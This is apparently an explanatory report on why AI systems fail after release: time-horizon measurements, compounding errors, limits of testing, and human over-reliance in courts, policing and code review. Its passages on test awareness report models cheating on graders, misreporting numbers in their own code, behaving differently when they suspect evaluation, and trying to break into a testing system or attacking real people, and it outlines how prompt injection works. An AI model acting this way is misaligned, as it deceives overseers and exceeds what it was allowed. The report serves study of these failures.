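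In May 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because few of them were long. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and that METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The November update added longer tasks, but its title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

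The tasks are also unusually tidy. They are self-contained, they have clear instructions, and a program can mark them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic test did. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, because employees who know the project would be quicker.

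Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

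### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any one of them. If every step has the same chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the per-step rate multiplied by itself once per step:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
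|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would fail nearly two-thirds of its 100-step tasks. Cutting its error rate to a tenth, from 1% to 0.1% per step, would let it do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is probably one reason why the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown so quickly.

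Real agents can do better than the table because they correct themselves. A coding agent runs the code, sees an error message and tries again. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This only works when a mistake produces a sign the agent can notice, such as an error message. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the computer usually reports that the command succeeded.

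Agents can also do worse, because their errors are often linked. An agent that misunderstands the request in step 3 of a 100-step task bases the remaining steps on that misunderstanding, and it will probably make the same wrong assumption when it reviews its work. A second copy of the model may well make the same mistake.

METR's results show how strong these links are. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had six identical results. Trying again could therefore help only with the mixed third, and only if somebody could recognise a good result.

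This also helps explain why the 80% horizon is so short. If failures were equally likely in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6. The published figures were 25 and 63 minutes. The estimates are noisy, but we would expect this shortfall if agents also fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

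OpenAI's internal figures are similar. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success depended only on task length, doubling the length should have squared the success rate, to about 21%. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may have given the agents only the more suitable long tasks.

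### Uneven ability

Agents' failures on short tasks reflect their uneven abilities. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The same researchers might do both jobs on the same day. The best model for one kind of work may not be the best for another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record score in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

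The clearest weakness is judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can mark either task, so these results fit the explanation about training, but judgement tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing knowledge that nobody has written down.

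Work inside companies needs a lot of judgement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of agents. The projected length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that the companies' own figures were only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

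The gap is probably real but may be smaller than these ratios. Naam took the projections from an extrapolation based on another index, not from METR's measurements. Real requests can also be vague, or impossible for anyone to carry out. If a fifth of even the shortest requests were like that, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

### The same model in two set-ups

Test results also depend on the set-up around the model. When ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzles, launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but it did so with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes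 both results from ARC Prize.

Both scores are correct. Astra can solve all the puzzles with the adapted set-up, but its score falls to 70.3% without it. The choice of set-up also affects the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard one, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Changing the set-up doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to different software, the 50% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Of the five models METR compared, only o3 and GPT-4o had success rates that changed too much to attribute to chance. But METR wasn't adapting the new software to a particular company's models.

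A business that builds a product on Astra supplies its own instructions and tools, so its customers don't get either of the set-ups that ARC Prize tested. The business may not have anyone with the time or skill to adapt its instructions and tools as carefully as somebody did for the 100% run, and its customers will phrase requests in ways it didn't plan for.

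## Why does testing before release miss errors?

A developer might test a chatbot on 10,000 prompts before releasing it. If a billion people then each send it one message a day, it will receive another 10,000 in less than a second. Many rare faults will therefore first appear after release, even if the developer designed the test well.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a product fails in a share p of its uses, and testers pick n of those uses at random. The chance that they see no failures is:

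(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, the rate could still be close to 3%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
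|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Published tests are far smaller than the 3 million trials needed to show that a fault occurs less than once in a million. If Google had answered all of Oumi's 4,326 searches correctly, the result would have shown only that its error rate on such questions was below about one in 1,400. If even one trial fails, the number needed for a one-in-a-million fault rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

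A computer can send a chatbot 3 million prompts fairly cheaply, but the replies also have to be graded. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, it produces about 3,000 false alarms, and people have to read all the flagged replies to find any real failures. If the grader also misses half of the real failures, testers need twice as many prompts to catch the same number.

### Test miles

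Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out what this means for driverless cars. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take more than 27 years to cover that distance.

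Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, testers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving any improvement. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that reliability tests would take "millions, if not billions, of miles". In Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars*, Paddock says that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions. Driving that far without a death would be consistent with a death rate 27 times that of human drivers.

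Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, mostly while running a public service. Measured in miles, most of the evidence that a car is safe enough to release therefore comes after its release.

Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, fewer than a million miles without an injury crash would be enough. One member of a mailing list for safety engineers read a similar figure for crashes off RAND's graph. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) added that the miles count only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. A million miles on dry roads, for example, are weak evidence of how a car will handle a flood.

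### When use differs from the test

AI developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. This measures how well the model does on data like its training data. If the data it receives in public use is different (a distribution shift), the test score may not reflect how well it does there.

A network that diagnosed skin cancer learned to rely on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The test photographs came from the same source, so the ink was a good clue in them too. But a mole that a patient photographs before seeing a doctor has no ink around it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues use this case in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) to show how a model can pass a test on randomly chosen examples because of a clue that will be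 missing in use.

A similar shift occurs with chatbots when people misremember things in their questions, as the altered questions in Stanford's news test showed. The world can also change while the product stays the same. The wrong deadline that five models gave Arizona voters had once been right.

### Models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models often have different faults in use. Distribution shift alone wouldn't explain this, because it would give the models the same faults. They attributed the differences to underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and pass the test, and nothing in the process selects the one that will work best in practice. Similarly, x + y = 10 has many solutions, and you can't find out which one somebody had in mind by checking the sum.

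In one study, researchers trained models with the same design on the same data and varied only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, but their results on harder, specially designed tests varied. This happened in every application the researchers examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A company could therefore retrain a product, get the same test score as before, and release a version that treats some users differently from the previous one.

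Earlier researchers had studied related ideas under names such as "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour and colleagues connected them to failures after release, in the kinds of systems that companies build. Their study predates today's chatbots, and repeating it on a leading model would require paying to train that model many times.

More recent evidence therefore comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, which can't isolate the effect of a random seed but does show that an average score still hides a lot. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a benchmark's success rate doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. They also list three products that failed in use after doing well enough in internal assessments: Replit's coding agent, OpenAI's Operator, and a New York City government chatbot that advised businesses to break the law.

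D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, of which they describe three kinds:

- Stratified tests report results separately for different groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- Shifted tests use data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred images or pictures from another instrument.
- Contrastive tests change one detail of a case and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

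Targeted tests find such differences much better than a larger random test would, but somebody must first think of the group, shift or detail to test.

### Why nobody can try every input

US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Testing alone could never establish this, because it would require 3 billion hours without such an error, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Aviation safety also depends on understanding how aircraft systems work. For example, the regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same result.

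Engineers can test a small enough program on every possible input. A controller that reads 20 on/off signals has about a million possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. Larger programs have too many, but engineers can often group inputs that the code treats alike. If a payroll program pays overtime after 40 hours, tests at 39, 40 and 41 hours will catch most mistakes in that rule.

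Developers can't test a chatbot on every possible message. Even if there were only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10^20 possible messages of 20 words. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 3 million years to finish. Real messages can be far longer, and the reply also depends on earlier messages, search results and any files the user has attached.

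Testing one request from each group of similar requests misses errors because nobody knows where a model's behavior changes. Two requests with the same meaning can get different results, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they reworded instructions. Results can also vary when the same request is repeated, so testing it once doesn't show that the model will always handle it correctly.

### Faults in the measuring

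A test can also overstate how well a model performs. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss test questions. If a model would get 70% of unseen questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76%. Someone who sees only that score can't tell how much of it comes from memorised answers.

Test tasks can contain errors, as many of τ-bench's airline tasks did. Graders also make mistakes, and the people who check the graders can be fooled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be broken, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and the grader was right.

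A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for such cheating, and treats the results as a minimum because the monitor may miss cases. In one cybersecurity test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

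*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a type of failure in which every signal in use looks the same as it would if the system were working. One example is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. No such policy existed, but nothing in the product checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's rules.

Errors can also go unnoticed during training. A one-line error in a widely used open-source training library made it adjust models incorrectly. The usual measure of progress kept improving, and the error was found only when a contributor compared the code with a published specification. In another case Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of checks while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of what it had been.

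Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents as silent, close to the half Paul and Nandy found in their own collection. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but one independent researcher chose the 36 incidents, mostly from court records, regulatory filings and published post-mortems. The paper also counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an AI failure, which is a stretch. It is more useful to distinguish failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. Bajaj puts most of the failures after release in the second group, which makes them much easier to fix.

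### When a model suspects a test

Testers also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is reasonable for missing knowledge, since a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't give it in either setting. The assumption is less reliable for choices, such as whether an agent respects a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task.

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

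The 96% doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, and the model may have considered the possibility of a test without believing it. The figure matters mainly if the model is less suspicious in ordinary use and acts differently as a result. In that case, only the other 4% of runs show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious. Ten thousand clean runs would count as 400, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. If the model is just as suspicious with real customers, the test results carry over much better.

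There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, though not always better. OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved the results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between test and real behaviour also guessed the test's purpose wrongly most often.

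This may explain a result from Fable 5.2, the public version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line named what the test measured, as OpenAI's more effective descriptions did. But this result comes from a single task in an experiment that took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

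Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 examine the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors linked an internal sign of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the other safety results, or in which direction.

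Reading what a model writes won't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals.

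XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. In simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic warned that the test doesn't predict behaviour in the real world.

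A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people outside the test. In later reconstructions, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, since a model that makes this mistake during testing can also make it in public use.

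### Attackers don't pick at random

The 3/n rule works only if failures turn up by chance, but an attacker looks for them. Suppose one message in a trillion makes an agent reveal a password. A billion people sending one message a day would send such a message about once every three years. An attacker who finds it can send it to thousands of agents the same afternoon, and the failure rate for those agents is no longer one in a trillion. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability scores measure only natural variation and accidental faults, so a product could score very well and still be easy to attack.

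Prompt injection is the main example for agents. An agent receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and the model must distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Conventional software can often separate commands from data with a fixed rule, but a model has only a learned tendency to do so, and an attacker can keep trying new wording until that tendency fails.

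Training can make such failures rarer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. This is progress against the attacks in the benchmark, but attackers can read about the benchmark and try other attacks. To show that a model will never follow a planted instruction, testers would have to try every text it might read, and they can't do that for the same reason they can't try every message.

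The UK government has made a similar point about safeguards in general. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of findings from two years of testing, describes protections as improving but adds that every system tested "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass". The statement doesn't mention prompt injection, but a company that connects an agent to email or a bank account would be unwise to assume that prompt injection is an exception.

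## Why do people who check AI output miss its errors?

Testing leaves many faults in place, so most AI products rely on their users to catch them. Chatbots display a notice asking people to check important information, coding agents propose changes for a programmer to approve, and face-matching software gives a detective a lead to investigate. Users often miss the mistakes, and psychologists had identified most of the reasons long before chatbots existed.

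### Why checkers stop checking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

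Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but even experts miss many of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation makes people more likely to miss its errors. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. The operator loses skill through lack of practice and has to watch for hours while almost nothing goes wrong.

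People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A more accurate model is still an improvement, since at those rates people would miss 0.3 targets per hundred images when targets are rare, compared with 3.5 when they are common. But a company that tested its reviewers on a model that makes many errors would overestimate the share they catch on a more accurate one.

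Mistakes in a language model's text are also hard to spot because they look like the rest of it. A careless human researcher tends to leave clues, such as a misspelled name or a missing page number, but a model writes an invented citation in perfect format, with a plausible court and year.

Checking properly can also take as long as doing the work. If a brief cites 30 cases and a lawyer needs 20 to 30 minutes to read the relevant part of each, checking them all takes 10 to 15 hours, which may be more time than the AI saved.

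### From chatbot to courtroom

The best-known invented citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. They got past several people before anyone stopped them:

1. The passenger's lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it made some up.
2. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was.
3. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases.
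4. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find several of them.
5. The judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written.
6. In June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned the two lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts.

The only check before filing was a question to the system that had made the error.

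Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has counted such cases since April 2025. His database held 2,334 on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who may have no lawyer to ask and no subscription to a legal database. But Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

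Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore counts errors that got past the first check but not a later one. It leaves out errors that a lawyer caught before filing and those that nobody has caught.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered. He may be right, but late additions to the database could shrink the decline. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now has about 944 from before 2026, a third more than it had that December.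 If the third-quarter count also grew by a third, the decline would disappear.

Some people rely on AI without having decided to use it. A senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, and the reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

### A firm with rules and a second check

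Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading law firms, had the safeguards one would recommend to a firm that used AI carelessly. It required lawyers to complete two tracked training modules before using generative AI and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything".

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings that contained invented and misquoted legal authorities. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the attached list contained dozens of corrections across several documents. Dietderich admitted that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy. According to the letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan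 & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm's separate citation review also missed the invented authorities, along with other errors that people had apparently made.

If two reviewers each miss one invented citation in ten, together they will miss one in a hundred, provided the second doesn't rely on the first. A reviewer who assumes the drafter has already looked up the cases will probably check page numbers and punctuation instead. The letter doesn't explain why the second check failed, though an emergency motion presumably left little time for it.

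Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors, which they had a strong reason to look for. The firm may have been less careful with its own work, since Atherton lists one of its briefs from July 2025 that allegedly cited a nonexistent case.

Even a lawyer who knows about an error may not fix it properly. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. His corrected version took out the quotation marks but still misdescribed what the cases had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

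### When the tribunal supplies the precedents

In August 2024, India's National Company Law Tribunal admitted a bank's insolvency application against a company called Essel Infraprojects. It relied on six precedents. An appeal tribunal upheld the order in September 2025 and repeated all six citations. Only in the Supreme Court did a lawyer for one of the company's suspended directors point out that they were fake, and the judges then checked each one. The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) sets out what they found:

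| Fault in the precedent | Number | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The citation doesn't exist | 3 | Looking up the citation |
| The citation belongs to a case with another name, and the quoted paragraph isn't in it | 1 | Looking up the citation and comparing the names |
| The case is real, but the quoted paragraph isn't in it | 2 | Opening the judgment and looking for the paragraph |

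The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited these judgments, and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had won, so it had little reason to question the precedents. On July 2, 2026, after 22 months, the Supreme Court set aside both decisions without ruling on who was right about the debt, and sent the application back to the tribunal. It noted that courts trust lawyers to cite real cases, and that judges would struggle if they had to verify every one.

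Looking up a case catches only the crudest errors. Hicks points out that checkers need a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to learn that a case has been overturned, and that only a careful reader will notice when a real case doesn't support the point it's cited for. She also cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client would catch that. If models invent fewer cases but keep making these subtler mistakes, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of bad briefs.

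### Reports without an opponent

A consultant's report has no opposing counsel to check its references. Deloitte's report for the Australian government was already public when an academic who knew the field noticed its invented references. Atherton also lists a South African Home Affairs white paper with fictitious references, apparently from AI, and a KPMG report on AI dated October 2025. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) appeared in June 2026, nearly eight months after the KPMG report's date.

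Reviewers of scientific papers rarely look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that their authors added 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Ordinary users check even less. In an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, and 34% said so for a Google search with an AI summary (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). People probably click less often than they say. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of the visits where a summary appeared.

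### When the answer is there and the user misses it

Checking is harder still for someone who doesn't know what a good answer looks like. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

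| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 95% | 56% |
| People using the same models | Under 35% | Under 45% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a condition and about as well at choosing an action.

Many users left symptoms out of their messages, so the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations. The models typically suggested about two possible conditions, only a third of which were correct, and users chose between them little better than chance. Each of these two problems lowered the success rate by roughly 30 percentage points.

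The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The models are also old now, and newer ones may ask better questions. But testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem, nor would testing it with simulated patients, who did considerably better than the participants.

### Arrests after a face match

Police forces commonly tell officers that a face match is only a lead. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurry frame from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photo. Before the arrest, police had shown six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the recording but not the theft itself, and she picked him out.

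Face recognition software searches a huge collection for the face most like the one in the picture. If the thief isn't in the collection, the software can still return an innocent lookalike, and a person who compares the two faces will probably see the resemblance too. That person's agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. An alibi or a phone's location would be an independent check, because neither depends on what the suspect looks like.

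In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people solely because of a facial recognition match or a line-up based on one. Atherton lists similar allegations from elsewhere, including one about a woman whom Maryland police detained in 2021.

### Twice the code, less review

Software companies keep better records of checking than courts or police forces do. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat.

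That could suggest that review held up, but the other figures show that it thinned out:

- The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company's total number of changes also roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went in without human review. Because the revert rate stayed flat, the number of reverts also roughly tripled.

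The faults may not have surfaced yet. The share of AI-written changes climbed most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so much of this code had been in use for less than six months. Developers also revert a change mainly when it soon causes a visible failure. They usually repair an older fault with a new change, and bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes concern old faults or new ones. But they found that fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change, which is some evidence against there being many hidden defects.

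A more favourable reading is that the automated reviewers replaced the human ones well enough, or that silent human approvals had never caught much. The study can't separate these explanations. It shows that a company can lose a good deal of human review without quick, visible damage, but it doesn't show that review worked.

In open-source projects, human checking seems to drop most among contributors who run fleets of AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%.

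### What helps people catch more

Warnings and training help less than one would hope. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses for lawyers.

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer works better than giving them an explanation with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people make decisions about meals with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw its suggestion, or had to wait for it. They followed bad advice less often than people who got the suggestion immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a company that competes on convenience has a reason to avoid them.

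Software can do some checks without relying on anyone's attention. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million real ones and flags those it can't find. An American court could run it on each filing. A similar service for Indian judgments would have flagged at least three of the tribunal's six precedents, but a clerk would still have had to open the others.

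Showing uncertainty also helps people catch errors, depending on the wording. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with the system less and answered more accurately. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect. In a product, this works only if the doubt appears on the wrong answers, and current agents are poor at identifying those.

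Links to the exact source passage make AI output easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in maze puzzles that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much quicker to verify, and did little otherwise. By that standard, highlighting the relevant sentence in a 60-page judgment helps much more than linking to the whole document. The passage must also be genuine and relevant. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that draw on real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

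Adding a second reviewer may not help if both people see the same output. In a follow-up to the flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. The Supreme Court of India described a similar failure at the London firm Pinsent Masons, where a junior lawyer accepted an invented quotation from a statute and the supervising partners didn't notice. A second reviewer should be more useful if they get the citations without the argument, or the scan without the AI's rating, and have to reach their own answer first.

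## How do developers decide that a product is ready?

Testing misses rare faults and users overlook many of the rest, so an AI company that waited for a product without mistakes would never release one. Developers have to decide which mistakes they can accept, and how many. The leading laboratories have written thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. For ordinary errors they rely mostly on judgement, and on whether the new model does better than the last one.

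### From test scores to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after an update to ChatGPT went wrong, describes its process in unusual detail. A new version went through these steps:

1. Automated tests. Staff run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and other subjects, and treat the scores as a rough measure of how useful it will be.
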